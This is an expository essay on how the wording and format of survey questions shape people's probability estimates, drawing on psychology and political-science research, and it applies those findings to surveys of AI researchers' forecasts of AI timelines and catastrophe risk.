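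Changing only the format seems to have smaller effects. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* describes people in Scotland judging how likely an avalanche is at each official danger level. Those who answered with a frequency, such as a number of slopes out of 100, sometimes gave lower figures than those who answered with a percentage chance. Whether the frequency was in slopes or days made no significant difference.

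The effect seems to run the other way when people read a risk instead of estimating one. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, tested ways of telling people in the UK how likely they were to die if they caught the disease. They recommend giving a percentage along with a frequency out of 10,000, because readers perceive the same risk as higher when it is written as a frequency. The two results are consistent, because if "50 in 10,000" feels like more than "0.5%", someone with a fixed feeling to express will give a lower probability when answering with a frequency. But Freeman and colleagues describe their effects as generally small, so the examples of rare events or the lack of any lower limit seem more likely than the switch from percentages to explain most of the fall in the public's answers.

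### Naming the parts

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. Their tree showed why a car might not start. It had six named branches, including the battery, the ignition and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch, and on average put 7.8 under "all other problems".

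Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, so those failures now belonged under "all other problems". Based on the estimates from the full tree, the estimate for that category should have risen to 46.8, but it rose only to 14. People mostly failed to notice what was missing, and experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler built a general theory around such results in 1994. According to *support theory*, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. A description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of two descriptions, A and B, must be true, the judged probability of A is

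P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B. The formula guarantees that a person's probabilities for A and for B add up to 100%. The theory departs from ordinary probability when a description lists the parts of an event. "Death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" covers the same deaths as "death from natural causes", but it can have more support because it reminds people of particular causes. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students gave a 58% chance that a random death in the United States was from natural causes. Their average probabilities for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

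Suppose that for Ana, "AI causes a catastrophe by 2100" has a support of 1 and "AI doesn't cause a catastrophe by 2100" has a support of 9. She will answer 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A survey instead asks about a catastrophe from terrorists using AI, from a war between AI-equipped armies, from people losing control of AI systems, or from anything else AI does. If this longer description has a support of 1.8, her answer rises to 1.8/(1.8 + 9), or about 17%. A survey could also list reasons a catastrophe might not happen, such as strict laws or slow progress. If this raised the support for "no catastrophe" from 9 to 15 and the support for "catastrophe" stayed at 1, her answer would fall to about 6%. Neither survey gives Ana new information, except perhaps by mentioning possibilities she had forgotten to consider.

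Support theory could explain why AI researchers gave a higher average probability to extinction from uncontrollable AI than to extinction from AI in general. Under the theory, a part can get more support than the whole if the description of the whole does not bring that part to mind. The narrower question mentions uncontrollable AI, but people answering the general question have to think of that danger themselves.

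Unpacking could also help explain why researchers expected machines to take so much longer to do every occupation than to do every task. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to name a job that would be among the last to go, which in effect unpacks the possibility that some job will remain. But for the median to fall from 30% to 2%, the support for "not yet" would have to grow about 21-fold relative to support for the alternative. A similar calculation gives a factor of about two for the causes of death and between five and six for the missing branches of the fault tree. Either the AI question had an unusually strong unpacking effect, or other differences between the questions account for much of the gap.

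If support theory is right, people have no probability for an event apart from how it is described, so in one sense their probabilities are constructed. But Ana's evidence and her way of weighing it may be quite stable, in which case she will give the same answer every time she sees the same description.

### A pull towards equal shares

The number of possibilities a question lists can also change people's answers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, propose that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The starting point is 50% each for two possibilities and 20% each for five. Psychologists call this starting point an *ignorance prior* and the resulting effect *partition dependence*, because the answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities.

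The effect can occur even if the question never lists the categories. In 2003 Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week. This wording makes people think of two possibilities, that Sunday will be hottest or that it won't. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which makes people think of seven possibilities, one for each day. On questions of this kind, 49% of people who got the second wording gave exactly the answer that splits the probability equally among the categories (one in seven for the days of the week), compared with 19% of people who got the first wording.

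Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether the second wording simply makes any event sound less likely. They devised a question in which equal shares would give the event more than a 50% chance, and the second wording raised the average answer from 61% to 72%. They also gave participants some real evidence, part of a recommendation letter, and asked them to judge a candidate's chance of getting a job. The median answer was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested one possibility for each candidate.

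Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans. They found the effect again, though weaker, in the recommendation letter question and most of the others. They did not find consistent support for the further result that wording also changes which bets people take. Slovic and Monahan's professionals also gave different probabilities depending on the form of the question, but made the same decisions.

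Partition dependence could explain a puzzle in the 2023 ESPAI. Researchers gave human extinction or disempowerment from AI an average probability of 16.2% in a question that suggests two possibilities. When they divided 100% among five effects of high-level machine intelligence, they gave "extremely bad" an average of only 9%. Suppose that each average mixes an equal share, with weight *w*, and a real credence, *c*:

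- two possibilities: 50% × *w* + *c* × (1 − *w*) = 16.2%
- five possibilities: 20% × *w* + *c* × (1 − *w*) = 9%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 30% × *w* = 7.2%, so *w* is 0.24 and *c* is about 5.5%, close to the median of 5% on both questions.

The calculation proves little by itself, because two unknowns can nearly always fit two numbers, and the questions differ in other ways. It also can't describe every researcher. If everyone gave equal shares a weight of 0.24, nobody could answer less than 12% to the question with two possibilities, yet at least half of the respondents did. A better guess is that about a quarter of the researchers gave an equal share and the rest mostly ignored it. The survey's raw answers could test this, because they should then cluster at 50% on the question with two possibilities and at 20% on the other. People in such a cluster would have taken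 their number almost entirely from the question.

The pull towards equal shares cannot explain the difference between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions. The dates 10, 20 and 40 years from now divide the future into four periods, the last of which includes "never". If each period got an equal share, high-level machine intelligence would have a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arriving by those dates. The medians in the fixed-years group were lower, at 10%, 30% and 50%, so the pull would have raised these answers and narrowed the gap between the groups.

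Partition dependence can't fully explain the fault trees either. With four branches, an equal share is 25%, so a pull towards equal shares could not bring "all other problems" down from 46.8% to 14%. People must also have overlooked the missing causes. Fox and Clemen argue that overlooking unlisted events can't fully explain partition dependence. The two effects seem to be separate, and a single survey question can easily produce both.

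### Asking for the value or for the probability

Researchers have tested counterparts of fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions in the laboratory, using quantities with known values, and they disagree about which form is better. In 2008 Ali Abbas and colleagues had people either compare a fixed chance, shown on a probability wheel, with different values of a quantity, or compare a fixed value with different chances. Fixing the value gave slightly more accurate and precise answers, and fewer that contradicted each other. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

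Researchers have also compared producing a range with judging one. They can ask Ana for a range that she is 90% sure contains the population of Thailand, or give her a range and ask how likely it is to contain the population. People who produce their own ranges usually make them much too narrow. In many experiments, their 90% ranges contained the truth at most half the time. In 2004 Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin reported that this overconfidence shrinks greatly when people judge ranges someone else has chosen.

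Someone who gives a 10% year and a 90% year for an AI milestone has in effect given an 80% range. If that range is too narrow, the 10% year will be too late and the 90% year too early. This would help explain why the public's 90% date for AI experience was too early to fit the answers about fixed dates. It does not explain the ESPAI's main timing gap, because the two groups there disagreed about the middle of the range, which can be right even when the range is too narrow. Asking about fixed probabilities also produced an earlier 10% date, whereas a range that was too narrow would make that date later.

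Zhu, Petrov and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. In it, 1,147 people took part in seven surveys, five of them on forecasting. One question was about the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble on 31 May 2024. In the *probability format*, people divided 100% among five ranges, such as 80 to 85 roubles to the dollar. In the *quantile format*, they gave five rates that they thought the actual rate had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. Everyone answered the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth surveys, with the formats swapped the second time, and answered three other sets in between.

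The correlation between people's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was .58 in the quantile format and .26 in the probability format. Accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy on the first and fifth for quantile answers, but 17% for probability answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend the quantile format for finding good forecasters. They also found more signs of confusion in quantile answers. Some people gave their five values in reverse order, and others gave values that rose and then fell, as if drawing a bell curve.

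The correlation measures how stable people's forecasting skill is, so the higher correlation when the probability is fixed isn't evidence that their beliefs are more stable in that format. Because the formats were swapped, a person's two scores in the same format came from different questions. A good forecaster could expect 90 roubles to the dollar one month and 100 the next and be right both times, so her accuracy would be stable even though her expectation had changed. Someone who never changed her mind could do well in one survey and badly in another because the world had changed.

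Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Zhu and colleagues simulated forecasters of known skill and found that when an outcome was unsurprising, nearly all of them got similar scores in the probability format. When the outcome was very surprising, only poor forecasters who had bet heavily on an extreme range could get a perfect score. Both problems make it harder to tell good forecasters from bad ones, even if they all report settled beliefs.

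A more relevant test would be to check whether each person's two answers fit one curve, since the swapped formats had her describe her uncertainty about the same quantities in both ways. News about the rouble would complicate the comparison, but researchers could allow for it by looking at how far people's forecasts moved in general between the surveys. Even if the answers matched, people could have had the curve beforehand or constructed it twice from the same knowledge.

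These experiments don't show which form of the AI timing question to trust. Abbas and colleagues' results slightly favour fixed years, and Zhu and colleagues' results favour fixed probabilities for a different purpose. Both studies used quantities whose values people would soon learn or could look up. Surveys about AI also have to allow for the possibility that the event never happens, which neither study had to do.

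### Effects of form when there is a right answer

These effects occur when people have good evidence as well as when they have nothing to go on, and even when the question has a provably correct answer. An effect of question form therefore doesn't by itself show that a person had no credence.

In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. You pick a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two to show that it is empty. The door you picked still has its original one-third chance of hiding the prize, so the other unopened door has a two-thirds chance, but most people think the two are equally likely. In *Partition–Edit–Count*, Fox and Levav describe the reasoning that produces such mistakes. People divide the situation into possibilities that seem interchangeable, cross out those that the new information excludes, and count what is left. Changing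 the wording, adding irrelevant information or grouping the possibilities differently changed what people counted and so changed their answers. People constructed wrong answers from the question even though they could have worked out the correct one.

An online experiment with 619 people came closer to testing what participants had in memory. They watched 100 numbers between 1 and 10 appear over a minute, then predicted how another 100 numbers from the same source would be distributed. Some showed their prediction by stacking 100 markers in ten columns. Others answered direct questions, such as what the 11th or 90th number would be with the new numbers ordered from smallest to largest.

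| | Drawing | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, on the scale of 1 to 10 | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Exactly correct answers | 49% | 26% |
| Share of numbers inside people's 80% ranges | 82% | 48% |
| Shift when the same numbers appeared in a different order | 0.4 | 1.2 |

People who had seen the same numbers could draw them rather well, so the information must have been in memory. The direct questions were a poor way of getting it out. About 60% of those who answered the direct questions gave at least one pair of numbers in the wrong order, and someone who saw only those answers might wrongly conclude that people had no real idea what they had seen.

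This is the best evidence here for a stored belief that people report badly, but people may have stored only scattered memories of the numbers ("a lot of eights, hardly any twos"), not probabilities. Placing 100 markers would then have led them to search those memories more thoroughly and construct more accurate probabilities than they could for a quick answer. Someone who has followed AI for years also has many memories to draw on, but she hasn't seen a sample of outcomes that shows how often AI causes catastrophes.

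A known correct answer is different from a settled belief. An effect of question form can't show by itself that a person had no credence, because she may have one and express it badly. A woman who weighs herself every morning in pounds has a belief about her weight, though she may well be several kilograms out if a doctor asks for it in kilograms. Similarly, a forecaster with a settled credence of 20% should be able to express it as odds of 1 to 4, or as a slice covering 72 degrees of a pie diagram. If her slice covers 100 degrees, she may be bad at drawing slices.

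The size of the effect is more informative, because it tends to shrink as people know more. Fox and Clemen found that the bias towards equal shares was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found a similar pattern in choices based on taste. People spread their choices across the groups in which the options were presented, but did so less when they had relevant experience or strong preferences. People with firm opinions seem to rely less on the form of the question, as one would expect if the effect depends on how much knowledge or preference they already have.

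Some researchers try to remove the bias. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) treat each answer as a mixture of the expert's underlying probability, a pull from the categories and a pull from the expert's earlier answers. With enough answers, one can estimate the weights and use them to recover the underlying probability. But their model assumes that an underlying probability exists. The calculation that produced a "real credence" of 5.5% for the ESPAI made the same assumption, and it would have produced a figure even if the respondents had no credence at all.

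A better test would compare how far the same person's answers move on different subjects. Suppose Ana knows the chance of dying from lightning and has a rough idea of the chance of dying in a car accident. A researcher could ask her about both, and about extinction from AI, first in percentages and then as "1 in X". If all three answers shrink by about the same factor, she probably has trouble with the format. If her figure for lightning stays the same, her figure for car accidents halves and her figure for AI falls by a factor of 10,000, the format still caused the changes, but it could move her AI answer that far only because little else constrained it.

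## Models in which a stable belief gives unstable answers

Political scientists were arguing over unstable survey answers long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. In 1956, 1958 and 1960, researchers in the United States asked the same voters the same questions about policy. A voter's answer in one interview was a poor predictor of that voter's answer in the next. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, concluded that many voters had no real opinion, even on issues that politicians had fought over for years, and picked an answer almost at random to be polite to the interviewer.

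Later surveys found similar instability. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes one that asked the same Americans in January and June 1980 whether their country should try hard to get along with Russia. Only about half gave the same answer both times, compared with the roughly 30% expected by chance, and 13% switched sides.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed Converse's evidence and attributed the inconsistent answers to vague questions. A voter may have a settled view of foreign aid and still find it hard to say whether it amounts to "agree" or "strongly agree". When Achen estimated the error caused by this vagueness and allowed for it, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. He also found that voters differed little in how well they understood the questions, which suggests that the error did not come mainly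 from an ignorant minority. On Achen's account, voters have stored opinions that they report with error, whereas Converse held that many voters have no opinion to report.

### What a third interview adds

Two interviews can't show whether people changed their minds or merely answered carelessly, because both make the answers differ. A third interview helps. Suppose the correlation between people's answers in one interview and the next is 0.54. Here are three invented explanations of that figure:

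| | First and second interviews | Second and third | First and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions never change, but answers contain error | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Answers are exact, but opinions change | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Some of each | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Random error affects each interview separately, so it weakens the correlation between answers from two interviews equally however far apart the interviews are. Real changes of opinion accumulate, so they weaken the correlation more over longer intervals.

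In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed how to separate changes in opinion from errors in answers. His method first estimates *reliability*, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in opinion, by multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third. In the bottom row, where the third correlation is 0.486 before rounding, reliability is 0.54 × 0.54 / 0.486 = 0.6. The correlation between people's real opinions in successive interviews is then 0.54 / 0.6 = 0.9, so their opinions changed little and most of the instability was error. The method assumes that reliability stays the same, that errors in different interviews are unrelated, and that earlier opinions affect later ones only through the opinions in between. If people remember an earlier answer and repeat it, their errors are related and the method overstates reliability.

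According to Zaller and Feldman, surveys with three and five interviews strongly suggest that almost all the instability in political answers is random. This counts against the view that voters keep changing their minds, but it doesn't distinguish Achen's explanation from Converse's. If some voters had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random, as Converse proposed, the correlation between answers in two interviews would also be the same however far apart the interviews were.

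The 49 researchers who answered the same question about AI in 2016 and 2019 would have to answer it at least once more before anyone could do this calculation. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts could provide longer series. But even a long series would not show the effect of a question's form if the form stayed the same. A wording that added ten percentage points to everyone's answer every time would leave the correlations unchanged, so the estimate of people's opinions would include those ten points.

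### Answers drawn from a mix of considerations

Zaller and Feldman reject both Converse's and Achen's accounts. A teacher in their study insisted that the government should spend more because education was in crisis. A month later, the teacher wanted spending cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention education. Converse would have to say that the teacher had no opinion, and Achen that the teacher had one opinion and reported it badly. Neither description seems to fit someone with two strong opinions that came to mind in different months.

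In Zaller and Feldman's theory, most people have reasons on both sides of most issues. A question brings some of these reasons to mind, especially ones they have thought about recently, and people answer by averaging them. Suppose that 80% of a voter's reasons favour more spending, and that she bases each answer on the first one she thinks of. She will support more spending in 80% of interviews, but will give the same answer in two successive interviews only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Her long-run leaning is stable, and Achen's method would detect this leaning and classify it as her true attitude.

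Zaller and Feldman tested the theory with interviews from 1987 in which people answered policy questions twice, a month apart. Some described what had gone through their minds as they answered. Among people whose reasons all favored the same side, between 87% and 96% gave the same answer both times, depending on the issue. Among those whose reasons were evenly divided, between 50% and 59% did, though there were at most 11 such people on any issue. Conflict between the reasons a person gave within one interview hardly predicted instability, so people were often unaware of the reasons they had left out.

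The model predicted that making people discuss both sides of an issue before answering would steady their answers by bringing more reasons to mind, but it didn't. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because people who got the ordinary question could more easily say that they had no interest in the issue, and many of the less informed did. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a few minutes of reflection will uncover a settled credence. Zaller later wrote that the fuller version of the model in his 1992 book overlooks some attitudes that are harder for political leaders to shape.

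The theory also explains systematic effects. In an experiment during the Cold War, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first been asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. The earlier question presumably made them think of fairness. Similarly, asking AI researchers to name an occupation that would be automated late, before they estimated when full automation would arrive, may have affected which reasons they considered.

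### Errors in counting memories

A theory about reasons for and against a policy doesn't give a number for a probability. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, offer one that does. They propose that people estimate how likely something is by counting. Someone who wants to know the chance of rain on a random day in Ireland searches her memory of past days and reports the share that were rainy. Her memory is imperfect, so each time she consults it there is a small probability, *d*, that she takes a dry day for a rainy one or a rainy day for a dry one. If *P* is the true share of rainy days in her memory, her answer will on average be

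(1 − *d*)*P* + *d*(1 − *P*) = (1 − 2*d*)*P* + *d*.

The first term on the left covers the rainy days she reads correctly, and the second covers the dry days she mistakes for rainy ones.

When an event is rare, mistaken cases can far outnumber real ones. Suppose *P* is 0.1%, *d* is 2%, and she has 100,000 memories. The event happened in 100 of them, and she recognises 98. She also misreads 2% of the other 99,900, or 1,998, as cases where it happened. She therefore counts 2,096 cases and answers about 2.1%, which is 21 times the true share, and more than 95% of the cases she counted are mistakes. Achen had noticed a similar problem with opinion scales, where someone whose real view is "strongly agree" can only err by seeming to agree less.

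Asking her repeatedly won't help, because far more of the random errors push the answer up than down, and the average of a thousand answers would still be about 2.1%. A researcher who knew *d* exactly could calculate *P* correctly as 0.1% from that average. But if he thought *d* was 1.9%, he would get about 0.2%, twice the right figure, and if he thought it was 2.1%, he would get a negative probability.

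Costello and Watts tested the theory on sums in which the errors should cancel. By the rules of probability, the chances of "cloudy" and "cold" must add up to the same total as the chances of "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". Each answer contains one *d*, so there are two on each side. When 83 people judged such sets of weather events, the two totals differed by an average of only 0.66 points on a scale of 100. Yet in 49% of cases the same people gave the combination ("cloudy and cold") a higher probability than one of its parts, which the rules of probability forbid.

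In a second experiment, with 66 people, Costello and Watts also used sums that the theory predicts will be too high by *d*. For example, the chances of "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy" add up to the chance of "cold", but people's answers for the two should add up to *d* more than their answer for "cold". Four such sums gave average excesses between 22.5 and 26.5 points. Two sums with a predicted excess of 2*d* gave 48.7 and 52.7, about double. Support theory can also explain why the parts add up to more than the whole, but it doesn't predict such regular amounts.

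These weather results are impressive, but they imply a *d* of about 25%, and under the formula nobody's average answer can be lower than *d*. If people made that many errors about AI, hardly anyone would put the chance of extinction at 5% or lower, yet at least half of the researchers in the 2023 ESPAI did. So the theory can apply to them only if their error rate was much lower than in the weather experiments.

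### A few imagined futures

Nobody has memories of human extinction to count, but in the model that Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) describe in *The Bayesian Sampler*, people can also count cases they imagine. In their example, someone at an English village fair wonders whether she can knock a coconut off a stick by throwing balls at it. She might imagine a single throw that succeeds. If she reported the share of successes, she would say 100%, which is absurdly confident. A sensible person would allow for having imagined so few throws.

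In the Bayesian sampler, she does this with a prior distribution, her expectation about probabilities in general before she pictures anything. If she pictures *N* cases and the event happens in *k* of them, her answer is

(*k* + β) / (*N* + 2β),

where β measures how strongly the prior pulls her towards 50%. If β is 1, one success in one throw gives 2/3. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater also estimated a value from ordinary English. They looked at how often phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful" occur and what percentages people attach to them, and found that a β of 0.27 fitted best.

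Suppose Ana pictures ten futures whenever someone asks her about an AI catastrophe, that her imagination produces a catastrophe 5% of the time in the long run, and that β is 0.27. These are the answers she might give:

| Catastrophes in ten imagined futures | How often Ana gets this result | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 2.6% |
| One | 32% | 12% |
| Two | 7% | 22% |
| Three or more | 1% | 31% or more |

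Ana might say 2.6% on Monday and 12% on Tuesday without having learned anything or changed her mind. Over many days her answers would average 7.3%, because the prior pulls them above the 5% her imagination produces.

Her average follows the same formula as in Costello and Watts's theory, with β / (*N* + 2β) in place of *d*. The pull towards 50% could therefore come from faulty memory or from reasonable caution, and people's average answers to simple questions can't show which. The theories differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost if the day is icy. In Costello and Watts's theory, people divide one error-prone count by another. In the Bayesian sampler, people picture icy days and judge the chance of frost as they would any other probability.

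This difference matters most for events that usually occur together. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater therefore asked 59 students about "icy" and "frosty" weather, and about "normal" and "typical" weather. They calculated eight sums that should average zero if Costello and Watts are right, and seven differed from zero in the direction that the Bayesian sampler predicts. The Bayesian sampler also best fitted the average answers of 40 of the students. In a second experiment, with 84 people and less closely related events, the sums no longer separated the theories, though the Bayesian sampler still fitted 52 people better. When they compared the full spread of each person's answers, the Bayesian sampler did better than Costello and Watts's theory if they assumed that people picture no more than 17 cases, but only as well or worse if they allowed more.

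In their simple forms, neither theory explains why an earlier question can change a later answer, or why people give an event a lower probability when its description lists unlikely examples. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater suggest that people start their search near what the question mentions, then move to related cases. *The samplr package* (2026) describes software for building models of this kind, including ones in which a choice biases a person's next estimate. If the search starts from the question's wording, the wording affects which cases a person considers, much as Zaller and Feldman thought it did in politics.

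### Two guesses from the same person

If people's answers really do vary around something stable, averaging several answers from one person should bring us closer to it. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this with eight questions of fact, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Participants guessed, and then unexpectedly had to make a second, different guess, some of them immediately and others three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, give the average squared errors:

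| Second guess | Error of first guess | Error of second guess | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| After three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |

Averaging helps when the errors are at least partly independent. If the right answer is 30% and someone guesses 20% and 36%, the average of 28% is closer than either guess. If she guesses 36% and 50%, the average of 43% is further off than her first guess. After three weeks she has probably forgotten how she reached her first answer, so her errors have less in common. Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same benefit in both conditions, though some earlier attempts to replicate the immediate version had given weaker results.

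The figures also show how much error the two guesses had in common. The squared error of an average of two guesses is

(first error + second error + 2 × shared error) / 4,

where the shared error is the average product of the two guesses' errors. Solving for it gives about 420 for immediate guesses and 318 for guesses three weeks apart. If further guesses behaved in the same way, averaging any number of them would never bring the squared error below roughly those figures. More than half of a typical guess's squared error would therefore remain even if the person waited three weeks between guesses. *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd* (2023) reports that averaging two estimates from the same person helped 93 of 150 participants in one experiment, but that these averages were no better than those of estimates from two different people.

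Vul and Pashler's result fits the idea that people draw their guesses from a stable internal distribution. But it would also appear if people had no such distribution and worked out each guess from whichever facts they happened to remember, because their errors on the two attempts would still partly differ. Participants also had to change their answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much their guesses would have varied without that requirement.

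### Testing the models on answers about AI

The Bayesian sampler accounts well for the day-to-day changes in Paul Christiano's numbers, which he said might range from 33% to 66%. If he imagined ten futures a day, each with a 50% chance of being a disaster, then with the same β of 0.27 he would answer 31% or lower, or 69% or higher, on about a third of days. The model also avoids the objection that a rational person can't keep swinging between two credences, because his credence stays the same and only his answers change.

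Differences between groups are harder to explain with these models. If random error typically moves each researcher's answer by 20 percentage points, most of the errors cancel in the average of 400 answers, typically leaving an error of about one point. But if the form of the question adds ten points to everyone's answer, the average is still ten points too high. At 20 years, the ESPAI's fixed-years group had a median of 30% and the other group 50%. With hundreds of people in each group, random error would almost never produce a gap that large.

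The pull towards 50% doesn't explain the gap either. If the researchers' underlying probability was typically 50%, as the fixed-probabilities answers suggest, both models predict that the fixed-years answers should also centre on 50%, since neither model moves a probability that is already 50%. If it was typically 30% or lower, the models don't explain why the fixed-probabilities group said that the chance would reach 50% in the same year, because they describe how people judge the probability of an event and not how people find a year to match a probability.

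The public's answers of 2% and 1 in 30 million are the hardest to explain with a stable belief, because the same people gave both. Costello and Watts's theory explains the 2% surprisingly well. If a graduate's underlying probability is 1 in 30 million and her *d* is 2%, she will answer 2% on average, nearly all of it error. With a *d* of 5%, she would answer 5% on average without rounding, contrary to AI Impacts' argument that someone with a tiny probability in mind would not say 5%.

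A fixed bias would shrink everyone's first answer by the same factor, but under this theory the factor would depend on the person's underlying probability. With a *d* of 2%, someone whose underlying probability is 60% says about 60% in the first survey, and would say about the same in the second if her errors disappeared. If the theory is right, people who began at 2% should have fallen to almost nothing, and the most worried people should have hardly moved. The Forecasting Research Institute could check this by comparing each person's two answers.

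The second number, 1 in 30 million, is hard to explain. To give that answer on average, the graduate would need a *d* no higher than 1 in 30 million, and reading a list of rare events can't have made her memory hundreds of thousands of times more accurate. The Bayesian sampler has a similar problem. If β is 0.27, she would have to picture about 8 million futures, all without a catastrophe, to give such a low answer. If she pictures ten futures each time, again all without a catastrophe, β must fall from about 0.2 for the first answer to about one three-millionth for the second.

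The list might have had that effect by suggesting to her that the survey was about probabilities far smaller than she usually considers. In that case, no catastrophe came to mind either time, so a stable state of mind can underlie both answers. But it contributes only "none out of ten", and nearly all of the difference between 2% and 1 in 30 million comes from what the survey led her to expect.

### Reported or constructed

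Costello and Watts define *P* as the estimate a person would give if she read her memory without error. She has never made that estimate, so the number isn't stored anywhere, though the memories that determine it are. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater go further and say that the brain doesn't represent probabilities at all. On both accounts, people construct the number when someone asks, as the constructive view holds. But their answers also vary predictably around a fixed value, as they would if people stored a credence and reported it with some error.

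Which description is more useful depends on what the question influences. An Irish person has lived through thousands of days of weather, and the form of a question about rain probably has little effect on which of them she recalls. Her answers may be noisy and too close to 50%, but they have a common source, and little is lost by treating them as reports of a credence. For extinction from AI, she has only arguments, news stories and films to draw on. If the question affects which of these she thinks about, or how far she moves her answer towards 50%, each form will have its own long-run average. The models give no reason to call one of those averages her credence. (Philosophers disagree about whether a stable disposition to give certain answers could be a credence in itself.)

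Repeated questioning could show which description suits a particular person. A researcher might ask Ana for the probability of an AI catastrophe once a month for several years, alternating between percentages and "1 in X". If she forgets her earlier answers and learns nothing important between questions, the random error in her answers in each format will average out. The two averages might then settle close together, or they might remain clearly different however many times she is asked.

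## Surveys that let people answer with a range

A survey could ask people whether they have a single probability or a range in mind, which would be faster than asking them the same question for years. Most surveys instead accept only one number, so people give one even if they are thinking of a range. Economists who study how older Americans plan for the future have looked for ranges behind such numbers, at first by examining how people round and later by asking them directly.

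### What a round number can hide

Every two years, the Health and Retirement Study asks thousands of Americans aged 50 and over for the percentage chance of events such as losing their job or moving to a nursing home. They can give any whole number from 0 to 100, but they mostly choose multiples of five. The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari suggested two reasons. A person who thinks the chance is 38% may say 40% because it is simpler, which adds a small reporting error to a stored credence. Someone else may say 40% to stand for a range because she has only a vague idea of the chance.

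In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Manski and Molinari used each person's answers to many questions to estimate how much that person rounds. Suppose Carol and Dan both answer 40% to a question. If Carol's other answers are all multiples of ten, such as 20%, 70% and 90%, her 40% could mean anything from 35% to 45%. If Dan's other answers include 38% and 62%, his 40% probably means something very close to 40%.

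In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (2018), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari extended this work to seven rounds of the study between 2002 and 2014. People's rounding habits were stable over time, and those with more education rounded less. About half of the respondents gave finer answers below 25% or above 75% than in between. Most answers about extinction from AI fall near the bottom of the scale, so a researcher who writes 5% could probably have written 3% or 7% if she had meant it. If answers still cluster at 5% and 10%, many of them probably reflect coarse attitudes.

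Rounding also depends on how a survey collects its answers. *Video in Survey Interviews* reports that more people rounded at least one numerical answer in live video interviews than in web surveys. A round number is therefore only a rough guide to how vague someone's opinion is.

### Asking whether the number is exact

In 2016 the same three economists added questions about dementia to the Health and Retirement Study. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, analysed the answers of 1,255 people who had never had a diagnosis of dementia. Each gave the percentage chance of developing it one day. The interviewer then asked whether the number was exact or whether the person had been rounding or approximating. Those who had been rounding or approximating got a second chance to answer, with either an exact number or a range. A few people gave a range straight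 away, and those who said they didn't know could also give one. These were the results:

| Answer after the follow-up questions | Share of people |
|---|---|
| The first number was exact | 34.8% |
| The first number was rounded, and the person gave an exact one | 14.3% |
| A range, or unsure of the chances | 46.5% |
| Unclear | 4.4% |

The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and a tenth of the ranges covered 80 points or more. People don't seem to have given ranges because they were confused. More educated people were more likely to give one, and scores on a test of mental ability made no significant difference. AI researchers are highly educated, and they have much less evidence to use than people judging their risk of dementia, for which medical studies give lifetime figures between about 14% and 37%. It would be surprising if fewer than half of them had a range in mind.

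These results support the view that many people have indeterminate credences, but many first answers seem not to have come from any range. If people asked for one number pick it from a range they already have, the number should lie inside that range. Yet among the 442 people who gave a number first and a range afterwards, 31% gave a range that excluded their own number, usually by more than five points. Among the 78 who gave a range first and then had to choose a number, over 90% chose one inside it, so stating a range does limit the answer that follows. Giustinelli and colleagues treat the later answer as the person's true belief and the first as a quick, error-prone version of it, though they accept that they can't observe what people were thinking. The follow-up may also have led some people to think again and form a new attitude.

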